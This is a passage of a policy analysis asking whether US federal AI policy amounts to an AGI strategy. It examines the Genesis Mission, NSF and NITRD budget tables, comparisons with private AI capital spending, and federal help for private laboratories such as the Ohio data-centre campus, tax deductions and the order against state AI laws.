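The call for research projects drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By October the Department of Energy had selected 297 projects involving 369 institutions, according to its anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The department had also brought Lux, the mission's first AI supercomputer, online at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in under a year. In June it agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

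These are mostly inputs to research, and it is too early to expect many results. The fact sheet describes its two featured projects in the future tense. One will apply AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants, and the other will simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day. Teams selected in July could hardly have finished by November, and one year is too short to tell whether American science is on course to double its productivity.

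Progress on the platform is harder to judge. Gil promised an early working version in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). In December the Department of Energy still wrote on its website that the mission "is building" the platform.

Gil told Axios that Genesis needs more money from Congress and a bipartisan law to outlast this administration. FASST, the Energy Department's Biden-era proposal for AI in science, never got past the planning stage. It also suggests that the department wanted something like Genesis before Trump returned to office and declared a race for AI dominance.

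### Could Genesis become an AGI programme?

A government trying to build AGI would want large computers, data that other developers lack and a way to automate research. Trump's order covers all three. It calls for systems that can support "large-scale model training", describes the federal government's scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection, and calls for agents to test hypotheses and automate research.

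The agents are the strongest part of this case. Much AI research consists of proposing a change to a model, running an experiment on a computer cluster and studying the result. Agents that learned to propose, run and study experiments in materials science might be able to do the same in machine learning. Genesis could therefore help automate AI research, the first step towards a decisive lead, even if Gil only wants better batteries and reactors.

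The department also has substantial computing power. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a slide presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, puts the combined speed of the department's computers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 4 zettaFLOPs, the computers would perform that many operations in about seven hours.

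A real training run would take much longer. The machines are spread across several laboratories, no run achieves their theoretical speed, and the figure is for low-precision arithmetic, which is faster but not accurate enough for some of the work. Training the largest current models probably also takes well over 10²⁶ operations. Still, the department could plausibly train a large general model if it gave up most of its other computing for a while.

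It would have trouble keeping up with the companies after that. All these supercomputers together use about 230 megawatts. The Foundation for American Innovation had asked for federal sites that could each supply five gigawatts or more to a data centre, over twenty times as much. IFP thinks the department may do better as a coordinator than as a leader, because industry spends so much more on computing. It also thinks the department should be clear about what any new model would add before paying for one.

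The partnerships are good evidence of Genesis's purpose, because the companies' contributions include access to their models. The government depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for general models, which makes it their customer, or at best their collaborator, and it is not obviously trying to overtake them. The models it plans to train itself are mostly specialised. IFP notes that many of the challenges need custom-built models because general language models won't be enough. A model trained on RNA structures won't learn unrelated skills such as legal work.

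Genesis may still give the companies modest help in building AGI. In exchange for their contributions, partners get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure, which could help them train models that are better at science. Trump's order requires rules on data access, security and the ownership of discoveries, but it doesn't require a partner's model to reach any particular level of ability. IFP worries that the public might get too little in return.

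A future president could probably create an AGI programme faster by converting Genesis than by starting from nothing, because Genesis already has a director, secure computers and agreements with the main laboratories. The department would need a target for general ability, many more AI researchers and far more money. It would also have to take over supercomputers that scientists already use, and those scientists would probably object strongly.

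## What do federal AI budgets show about priorities?

Spending can be evidence of a government's priorities because money given to one programme isn't available to others. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, President Trump asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the office that would run the Genesis Mission. In the same budget, he asked for $54.6 billion for a Pentagon group that works on drones and similar systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

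Spending is weaker evidence of a government's priorities than of a shopper's, because a shopper makes the whole decision alone. The president proposes a budget, Congress changes it, and agencies decide how to spend much of what they receive. A budget figure is evidence about the priorities of whoever chose it, so it matters which stage the figure comes from.

### How $16.7 billion became $8.8 billion

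The amounts authorised, requested, appropriated and available to spend can differ widely, as they did for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorised $16.7 billion for the agency for fiscal 2025. President Biden requested $10.2 billion, and Congress then appropriated $9.06 billion. NSF could use only $8.83 billion of that, because the other $234 million, for building research facilities, depended on an emergency designation and was left out of the one sent to Congress in March 2025.

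Even the $8.83 billion is not quite what universities spent that year, since an NSF research grant lasts three years on average. The figures come from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), which allows the same comparison for other years, here in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Authorised | Requested | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 10.49 | 9.88 |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 11.35 | 9.06 |
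| 2025 | 16.71 | 10.18 | 9.06 (8.83 usable) |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 3.90 | 8.75 |
| 2027 | 18.92 | 3.96, plus 0.90 for an Antarctic ship | – |

Appropriations have been fairly steady, although the authorisations alone would suggest a major scientific build-up and the requests alone would suggest that the United States had given up on university science in 2026. Congress provided more than twice what Trump requested for 2026, so his low request is good evidence of his priorities but poor evidence of what the government as a whole did.

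### Five years of AI budgets

The fullest public count of federal AI research spending comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across agencies. It separates "core" AI research, where AI is the main subject, from the AI parts of other work, such as robotics or the management of medical data. The table below combines figures from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), NITRD's supplement for fiscal 2025, NSF's request and two other sources. Amounts are in millions of dollars. R marks a request, and E marks an agency estimate based on enacted appropriations. Unmarked figures are actual or current funding.

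| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research, core only | 1,413 | 1,555 | 1,604 E | 1,252 R | – |
| Civilian AI research, including the AI parts of other work | – | 3,106 | 3,337 E | 2,187 R | – |
| NSF's own count of its AI funding | – | – | 965 | – | 655 R |
| NSF computing infrastructure for all sciences | 256 | 235 | 207 E | 40 R | – |
| Defence AI research, core only, including DARPA | 577 | 682 | 754 E | 582 R | – |
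| Defence research on robotics and autonomy | 320 | 347 | 287 E | 197 R | – |
| Pentagon autonomous warfare group | – | – | – | 226 | 54,600 R |
| CAISI | – | – | – | 11 | 28 R |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Gates and Szakal (2026), officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the CAISI figures in *NIST Budget Update*.

Federal funding for civilian AI research grew modestly until 2025, but Trump's 2026 budget request would have cut it by about a third. Total federal funding for AI research, including the military's, would have been $2.8 billion, about 1.6% of the $181.4 billion that the Congressional Research Service calculated he was requesting for all research and development.

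The real cut is probably smaller. NITRD says agencies usually spend more on high-priority computing research than they requested, because they receive more good proposals than they had planned for. For 2025, agencies requested $3.3 billion for AI research and later estimated that they had $4.2 billion, about 26% more. If the 2026 request was too low by the same proportion, the cut would be about 15%. Congress had also enacted its own 2026 appropriations by the time NITRD published these figures in May 2026, a year after Trump sent his request. It gave NSF much more than he requested, so NSF's AI research may have avoided most of the cut.

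Figures in the table still conflict with some of the administration's statements. In September 2025 the White House (2025) told agencies that its top research priority for fiscal 2027 was world leadership in technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Seven months later, NSF requested 32% less for AI than it had planned to spend in 2025.

### Why the totals disagree

The figure for federal spending on AI research in fiscal 2025 depends on what is counted. Core research comes to $2.4 billion. Adding the AI parts of other programmes brings the total to $4.2 billion, and excluding the Defense Department lowers that total to $3.3 billion. NITRD has described the series on its website as "nondefense" investment, although the agency tables include both the Defense Department and DARPA.

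Totals for individual agencies also depend on what is counted. NSF's AI research in 2025 comes to $549 million if only core work is counted, or $890 million if the AI parts of other programmes are included. NSF itself gives a total of $965 million but warns that some of this may overlap with other topics.

Agencies also revise their figures a good deal. NITRD first put total AI research for 2024 at just under $3.0 billion and later at $3.9 billion. Between the two estimates, the Energy Department's core figure rose from $158 million to $292 million, and Veterans Affairs' rose from $10 million to $47 million. Some of the increase was probably new work, for the reason NITRD gives, but some may be relabelling, because agencies have an incentive to describe borderline projects as AI when AI is the president's priority.

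The largest gaps come from spending outside NITRD's scope. NITRD covers research, so it leaves out most of what agencies spend on drones or chatbot subscriptions. It also leaves out tax breaks and loans for private companies. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, takes part in the programme but has no line in its tables, and classified work elsewhere may be missing too.

These problems matter more for headlines about total "AI spending" than for comparisons within one series. The government plans to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI if the Pentagon's whole drone request counts, but less than $2 billion if only civilian research with AI as its main subject counts. Neither figure measures how much the government wants AGI.

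### What the largest lines pay for

It is more informative to sort the money by what it would buy.

| Purpose | Largest lines | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Applied use | Pentagon autonomous warfare group | $54.6 billion requested for 2027 |
| Applied use | AI research at the National Institutes of Health | $1.26 billion estimated for 2025 |
| Compute | Energy Department's AI and quantum office, which would run Genesis | $1.2 billion requested for 2027 |
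| Compute | NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility | $81 million requested for 2027 |
| Basic research | NSF's AI programme | $655 million requested for 2027 |
| Basic research | DARPA's core AI research | $242 million requested for 2026 |
| Testing | CAISI | $28 million requested for 2027 |

The categories are rough. NSF's AI money also pays for education and computing, and some medical research produces methods that are useful elsewhere. But reasonably reclassifying items would not change the order much, because the first line is about 16 times as large as all the others combined.

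That line belongs to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon dissolved the group's predecessor, Replicator, in late 2025. Replicator was a 2023 initiative to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. The group's 2026 budget was $225.9 million, so the new request is about 240 times as large. An official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covered "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, operations, training and maintenance, so some of the apparent growth may come from putting scattered programmes under one office.

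This money pays for equipment and the people who operate it. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that when officials presented the budget, one said the roughly $70 billion for drones and defences against them was "all going into existing systems". The same officials described a separate category of presidential priorities that includes AI and data infrastructure. A large military computing cluster would more likely be funded there than under drones, though "data infrastructure" can also mean more routine spending.

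Congress may not provide the money in the form the Pentagon wanted. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the group's request relied on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. By June, senior senators doubted that another such bill would pass (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*). In November, the Senate's appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the money requested as one-time funding into the regular defence bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). They reasoned that drones, munitions and air defence need steady annual increases (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*).

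Even if Congress refuses most of the $54.6 billion, the request will still be strong evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. It would be weaker evidence that the Pentagon was willing to give up other things to get it, because a department that asks for money outside its regular budget does not have to choose between drones and its other needs.

The compute lines are much smaller. The largest, $1.2 billion for the Genesis office, is in a budget that would cut non-defence research by 10%, as Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*. Electronics research was the only one of NITRD's twelve categories to grow in the 2026 request, to $1.07 billion. DARPA accounted for nearly all of it and asked for about four times as much for electronics as for core AI research. Better chips would help anyone who wanted to build AGI, but the military also needs them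 for communications and secure computing.

University researchers would have lost computing power under the same request, which proposed cutting NSF's funding for research computing infrastructure from $207 million to $40 million, although construction of new facilities is funded from a different account. In its 2027 request, NSF promises to take its shared AI computing scheme, the National AI Research Resource, beyond the pilot stage, but the request's AI chapter gives no cost. If the government wanted academics to compete with the frontier laboratories, it would presumably have named a very large sum.

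Testing receives the least money, though CAISI's budget would rise from $11 million to $28 million even as the same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%. In their presentation, Gates and Szakal list work on cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese models, and "assessing the state of AI progress". That last item is the closest these budgets come to funding a way to notice that AGI is near. Gates and Szakal also say the money would speed up worldwide adoption of American AI, so even the testing budget has a commercial purpose.

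The White House science office, OSTP, has an even smaller budget than CAISI. It requested $7.965 million for 2027, the same as in the previous two years, according to a July hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). OSTP can operate with this amount because it mainly writes plans for other agencies to carry out, but it could not also fund its own technical programme.

### Is there a line for AGI?

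The Energy Department's request for Genesis does not name AGI. Neither do NITRD's supplement and the AI chapter of NSF's 2027 request, which come closest to doing so in their descriptions of basic research.

NITRD lists "perception, representation, learning, planning, and reasoning" among the abilities that next-generation AI research should improve. These overlap with the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI. NSF calls its programme "AI and the Future of Intelligence" and plans to support work on "architectures beyond deep learning", the method behind today's models. If language models do not lead to AGI, this research might produce an alternative.

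Neither document sets a level of general ability for the research to reach or gives these topics their own budget. NSF lists them alongside robotics, cybersecurity and uses of AI in farming and transport. AI researchers have worked on learning and reasoning since the field began, so a grant for a better planning algorithm does not imply that the agency expects or wants AGI.

NITRD includes research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI under security and resilience, and NSF's list includes interpretability and control. This safety research carries out part of the Action Plan's recommendation, but its funding is also included in larger totals, so readers can't tell how much the government spends on keeping advanced AI under control.

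DARPA is the most likely place for a small project on general reasoning. NITRD's tables report DARPA's core AI research as a single total, which could easily include such a project. But the requested total fell by a quarter, from $324 million in 2025 to $242 million in 2026, and an agency that had just been ordered to pursue AGI would normally ask for more.

### How the figures compare with private spending

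Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to the latest company forecasts compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier.

Federal civilian AI research came to an estimated $3.34 billion in fiscal 2025, the latest year for which agencies have based their figures on enacted appropriations. The midpoint of the companies' forecasts, $730 billion, is about 220 times that amount. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies invested more than $210 billion, or roughly $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they would match a year of federal civilian AI research in about a day and a half, and DARPA's entire request for core AI research in less than three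 hours.

The ratio depends a lot on which federal figure goes into it:

| Federal figure | Amount | Private spending is larger by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research, 2025 estimate | $3.34 billion | 220 |
| Civilian AI research, 2026 request | $2.19 billion | 330 |
| All AI research including defence, 2025 estimate | $4.19 billion | 170 |
| Computing infrastructure for all federal research, 2025 estimate | $1.89 billion | 390 |
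| Pentagon autonomous warfare group, 2027 request | $54.6 billion | 13 |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts private spending at as much as $828 billion if SpaceX, which now includes xAI, is added. That would raise the first ratio to about 250. A bipartisan group of senators proposed spending $32 billion a year on civilian AI in 2024, but even then the four companies would have outspent the government by more than 20 to one.

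The usual comparison, in the first row, sets the companies' capital spending on buildings, chips and equipment against a federal figure that is mostly grants and salaries. The companies' totals understate their AI spending by leaving out researchers' pay, and overstate it by including Amazon's warehouses and many servers that will run ordinary business software. The fourth row compares infrastructure with infrastructure and gives a larger gap, though the federal figure also includes some software.

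None of these ratios shows what share of the money is for AGI. A data centre can train a frontier model one month and serve adverts the next, and the companies don't publish a breakdown. But whatever the government's aims, the federal research budget is far too small to compete with the companies at training large general models.

### Does private money make public money unnecessary?

The federal budget may be small because the government isn't trying to build AGI, which is the simplest explanation, or because it wants AGI badly but sees no reason to pay for it. If investors are already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, another $5 billion from taxpayers might make hardly any difference. Buchanan seemed to take this view of data centres.

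NITRD's supplement partly supports this explanation, because it describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". But the stated aims of that research are dominance in AI, economic competitiveness and national security, so the companies could be meeting a federal goal other than AGI.

The two explanations imply differences in the rest of the government's behaviour. Officials who were relying on companies to reach AGI would want to know how close the companies were and what would happen if they got stuck. They would pay for important work that the companies neglected, and would probably ask for something related to AGI in return for land or loans. Officials who only wanted a strong AI industry could do without all of this as long as American products kept selling.

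The budgets give some evidence on the first two points. CAISI's work on the state of AI progress is a sign that the government wants to track it, but $28 million has to cover this and all of CAISI's other testing. Research on alternatives to current methods is the clearest example of work that companies might neglect, since it could take ten years and produce nothing they can sell. The Action Plan called for more investment in this research, yet NSF's AI request for 2027 is about a third below its 2025 level.

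A sharp fall in private investment would best test whether private money has been standing in for public spending on AGI. Such a fall is no longer far-fetched, since four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026, and companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on a single day in October. If investors pulled back and the government paid to keep the largest training runs going, with milestones for what the models could do, then private money had probably been filling that role. If officials let frontier training shrink and kept buying cheaper models, AGI was probably never the goal. A general rescue of the technology industry would be harder to interpret, because a government might do that just to protect jobs and pensions.

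The drone request shows that the administration will ask for very large sums when it wants a technology, but it does not settle whether AGI is a priority. The Pentagon has to pay for weapons itself because private investors have no reason to buy them for the army. AGI, however, can attract private funding because companies expect to make money from it.

### What the cuts to science add

The proposed cuts at NSF go beyond AI. Under the 2027 request, the agency would make about 2,900 new awards instead of 7,400, and the number of graduate students it supports would fall from 40,200 to 13,000. The directorate for computer science would lose 63% of its budget. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that private capital can't replace public science, and that cuts like these would weaken the country's long-term position as China expands its research.

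AI does better than most subjects at NSF. It would take up about 17% of the agency's regular budget in 2027, up from 11% in 2025, because the cuts elsewhere are deeper. The larger share is evidence that AI is a priority within the agency, but AI could still receive less money than before.

The cuts seem to suggest that the administration doesn't expect a long contest over advanced AI, since it would need trained people to win one. Expecting AGI within two years could explain the cuts to fellowships, but not those to this year's research into new methods, because only the graduate students would finish too late to matter.

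The cuts are also hard to reconcile with an adoption strategy. The same budget would end federal support for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers improve production and adopt new technology. The programme costs $175 million a year and is the kind that Ding's argument about diffusion would support. A government that thinks slow adoption is the main obstacle should want more of this help for small firms.

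So the cuts probably reflect the administration's view of civilian spending more than its expectations for AI. Congress has resisted them. The House's draft for 2027 keeps the full $175 million for manufacturers, and lawmakers had already rejected most of the proposed cut to NSF for 2026. NSF also funds telescopes, Antarctic stations and university research nationwide, so lawmakers may have protected its budget for reasons unrelated to AGI.

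## Does federal support for private laboratories amount to an AGI strategy?

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate at the White House. Stargate is a company that builds data centres for OpenAI, and its partners planned to invest $500 billion over four years, none of it federal money. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) names the first investors as OpenAI, the Japanese group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Only MGX had state backing, which came from Abu Dhabi.

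OpenAI wrote that it wanted to develop AI, "and in particular AGI", for everyone's benefit, and called Stargate "critical on the path". Fortune (2025) quotes SoftBank's Masayoshi Son telling the White House audience that AGI was "coming very, very soon". Trump talked about 100,000 new jobs and promised executive orders to get the data centres enough energy.

The president endorsed Stargate, but it gave him no programme to direct. The government has since given AI companies more practical help. Besides research money and military contracts, it has given them faster permits, land, tax breaks and some protection from state laws, and it has lent to or invested in their suppliers.

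### Permits and federal land

On 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up data centre construction. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power to train AI models or run them. Factories that make chips, transformers, gas turbines or network switches can also qualify. None of the order's criteria depends on how capable the AI will be. A project is eligible if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if any of four cabinet secretaries selects it.

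Trump told agencies to exempt more kinds of construction from full environmental review and to look for suitable sites on polluted industrial land. The Interior and Energy departments were to offer land, and the Defense Department could lease space on its bases. The Commerce Department was to start a financial support programme that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost would not normally trigger an environmental review. As usual, all of this depended on appropriations.

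The order also revoked Biden's January 2025 order on data centres. Biden had wanted companies that built on federal sites to assess the national security implications of the models they developed there. Trump's order has no equivalent, so federal land now comes with fewer conditions related to advanced AI than Biden had planned.

### Ten gigawatts in Ohio

The clearest example of this help is at the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In March 2026 the Energy Department announced that it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for data centres that would use 10 gigawatts. The Foundation for American Innovation had asked for sites of at least 5 gigawatts.

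SB Energy plans to build 9.2 gigawatts of gas power for the campus, with $33.3 billion that Japan committed under a trade agreement with Trump. Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), citing Heatmap News, says this could be the largest fossil-fuel power plant ever built in the United States. It also reports that the administration is racing to finish the environmental review.

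The conditions are mostly about electricity. The Department of Energy (2026) lists SB Energy's commitments:

- pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines, which it is building with the utility AEP Ohio;
- pay for a faster clean-up of the site;
- offer spare power to the grid;
- use less power, or supply some back to the grid, in emergencies.

The campus "could" also support research on fusion and quantum computing, but the department does not describe any computing time that SB Energy must set aside for that research.

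In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy and Power America’s AI* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright cites power, jobs and winning the AI race as reasons for the deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presents the power project as a success for Trump's trade policy.

The government also has unusual influence over who uses the site. Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing for Data* that the government controls the project's power supply and that Lutnick was helping decide who would get it. OpenAI was among the most interested companies, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him. A government that wanted AGI could have used this strong bargaining position to give the power to whichever company promised either to reach an agreed level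 of AI ability or to reserve some of the site's computers for a federal training run.

In August OpenAI announced that it would lease about 8 of the 10 gigawatts for 20 years, with the first 800 megawatts ready in 2028. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, describes promises about local hiring, water and community grants, but none about models. Officials may have asked for more in private. It was also unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on federal land, because SB Energy's permit applications covered just over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. If they aren't, the main federal contribution will be power and quick permits.

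That contribution is hard to price. The Journal estimated that the whole project could cost more than $500 billion including chips, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. At an 8% annual cost of capital, each month that a finished gigawatt sits idle for lack of power costs a company about $330 million, so fast permits could be worth a great deal to OpenAI without costing taxpayers much.

The property tax break comes from local government. Pike County (2026) proposed in November to exempt each data-centre building from property tax for 15 years, in return for payments totalling $1.5 billion if all 17 buildings go up.

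### Tax breaks, loans and shares

The largest federal subsidy is probably a tax break that most people would not think of as AI policy. Trump's 2025 tax and spending law lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment, and of research carried out in the United States, from their taxable profits. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the equipment provision would cost about $360 billion over ten years and the research provision about $140 billion. These figures cover every industry, so they include deductions for haulage firms' lorries as well as Microsoft's servers.

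The benefit to each company is smaller than it might appear from these figures, because the company would have got the deductions eventually. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting the cost of $10 billion of servers saves a company $2.1 billion. It now gets all of that in the first year, rather than over six tax years under the ordinary schedule. If money is worth 8% a year to the company, getting the savings earlier is worth about $260 million, or 2.6% of the servers' price.

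If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend half of the about $730 billion they plan to invest in 2026 on qualifying equipment, the same 2.6% comes to roughly $9.5 billion, nearly three times what the government spends in a year on civilian AI research. This rough estimate suggests that AI companies benefit more from tax law than from the federal programmes with AI in their names.

These deductions are not well designed for a laboratory trying to build AGI. They are worth most to companies with profits to tax, and OpenAI has been losing money. It may benefit indirectly if the deductions lead its landlords to charge lower rents. The law also lets manufacturers deduct the cost of new factory buildings immediately, but data-centre buildings generally don't qualify.

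Federal loans and share purchases have gone mainly to suppliers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the electricity. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. Intel was far behind Nvidia in AI chips, so the purchase makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on factories in Taiwan than as a way to reach AGI quickly.

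In June 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the federal government might take shares in the laboratories themselves. A few weeks later, Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a US sovereign fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). No deal with OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have followed by early December.

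Altman's idea differs from the Intel purchase because the companies would give shares away instead of raising money. If AGI made the laboratories enormously rich, the public would share in the gains. That is a way to prepare for AGI, though it would also give the government a financial interest in the companies' success.

### The "backstop" dispute

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025 that the company was looking for support from banks, private equity and perhaps government, and used the word "backstop" for a federal guarantee that would help it borrow. OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, while its revenue was running at around $20 billion a year.

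A guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. It lowers the interest rate because lenders take less risk, and it costs the guarantor nothing unless the borrower defaults. Many people therefore heard Friar's remark as a request for taxpayers to cover OpenAI's losses.

Friar wrote later that day that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had confused her point. The next day Sacks, who was still AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major companies at the frontier and that others would replace any that failed. He also doubted that anyone had really asked for a bailout, but said the administration did want to make it easier to get permits and generate power.

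Altman also said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. He had discussed them for American chip factories, which he considered a different matter. He thought governments might reasonably build and own AI infrastructure if they also got the benefits, and he liked the idea of a national reserve of computing power.

In October, OpenAI urged the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. On $10 billion of servers, that credit would be worth $3.5 billion, about 13 times the value of the immediate deduction.

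Sacks's answer left room for other kinds of public financing. Trump had told the Commerce Department in July to offer support that could include loan guarantees for data centres, and Sacks did not withdraw that instruction. He ruled out rescuing a failing company, which is different from guaranteeing a loan for a new project, though the two can overlap because a guarantee commits the government to paying if the project fails.

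A private company, Nvidia, eventually gave OpenAI something close to what Friar had described. In July 2026 it was in talks to guarantee roughly $250 billion of financing for the Ohio campus. By August the amount had fallen below $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives the figure as $105 billion. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers were under way.

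Nvidia had a clear commercial reason to take the risk, since OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the campus. The government's interests are just as clear from its published conditions, which are mostly about electricity bills, jobs and cleaning up the site.

As of December 2026, private companies still carry the main financial risk of OpenAI's expansion, while the government helps with power, land and taxes. This arrangement could change if private lenders lose confidence. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its latest quarter, so it could absorb a large loss, but a failure on this scale might also hurt its other customers and the banks. Sacks's argument that rivals would replace a failed laboratory is much weaker if the rivals fail at the same time.

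### The order against state AI laws

In an executive order on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to propose a single national framework for Congress to enact. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on judges, Congress and how much states fear losing the money.

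The order would benefit many companies besides the laboratories. It singles out a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems, which would affect employers and lenders that use AI as well as the companies that develop it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is more relevant to AGI, because it requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Getting rid of that law would directly help the laboratories, though its main requirements are a small expense for companies spending tens of billions of dollars. The order doesn't mention AGI and requires nothing of the companies in return.

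This was the administration's second attempt. The first, a ten-year ban on state AI rules, passed the House in May 2025 but never became law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says such proposals rest on the belief that each month of extra speed helps national security more than oversight could by reducing risk. It argues that the speed doesn't produce a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, despite heavy spending by American companies.

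That is a good objection to deregulating in order to win a race to AGI, but someone who expects a decisive breakthrough soon could reply that even a short lead would be enough. The article's other main objection, that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors and customers, applies equally to deregulating for adoption. A hospital, for example, may be more willing to buy AI if it knows who is liable for mistakes. Removing rules helps adoption only if those rules were discouraging buyers.

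### The case for calling it an AGI strategy

In the first half of 2025, the AI Now Institute accused the government of being the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI. It cited mainly Klein's interview with Buchanan and Trump's first AI order, neither of which gave companies much support. The evidence is much stronger now, because the tax law, the Ohio campus and the order against state laws all came later.

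The institute also argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Because AGI could supposedly solve almost any problem, people can use it to justify almost any harm, including the climate damage from new data centres. A government might then help companies pursue AGI without deciding whether it shares that aim. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes the related argument that promises about AGI keep attracting money and political attention because they are set too far in the future for anyone to check. The paper studies what promoters of AGI say, so it can't establish that they have persuaded officials.

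A moral argument that federal support amounts to an AGI strategy doesn't depend on persuasion. On the day OpenAI appeared with the president, it announced that it was building AGI. Officials have since made that goal easier to achieve, knowing what it was. They could have attached conditions to their support, as Biden meant to do on federal land, but mostly chose not to. If OpenAI builds AGI in Ohio with power that the commerce secretary helped allocate, it would be strange for the government to deny any involvement.

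Whether the government shares responsibility for AGI is a separate question from whether it is trying to get AGI, and the evidence for shared responsibility is much stronger. A bank that lends money for a dam shares some responsibility for the valley that the dam floods, at least if it knew about the flooding and could have insisted on a different site. But it would be misleading to say that the bank had a strategy of flooding valleys, because it wanted to earn interest and would have financed a shopping centre on similar terms.

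In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI, partly out of fear of Japan. AI Now cites the initiative as a failure. But it was a public programme with technical aims and a budget, and nothing the government now does for private laboratories is similar.

### The case against

Many companies with no interest in AGI get the same help. A factory that makes electrical transformers can get faster permits under the July 2025 order, and almost any profitable business can use the tax deductions. Much of this support would also be worth having if AI stopped improving. New transmission lines could serve steelworks and electric cars, and chip factories would still make the country less dependent on Taiwan. The administration has also been willing to restrict the release of new models, which would be odd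 if it wanted AGI as fast as possible.

Supporters of AI Now's view can reply that the breadth of federal support is weak evidence against an AGI strategy. AGI needs chips, electricity and buildings, as does most of the economy, so even a government secretly pursuing AGI might choose broad measures, which would be easier to get through Congress than a subsidy for OpenAI. The benefits are also concentrated in practice, since few companies other than the largest cloud firms and laboratories can use gigawatts of power.

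Both sides are partly right, though broad eligibility is only weak evidence against an AGI aim and concentrated benefits are only weak evidence for one. A more useful test is to compare each measure with what the government would have done if it had wanted only adoption, or only AGI.

| Measure | If the aim were only adoption | If the aim were AGI | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
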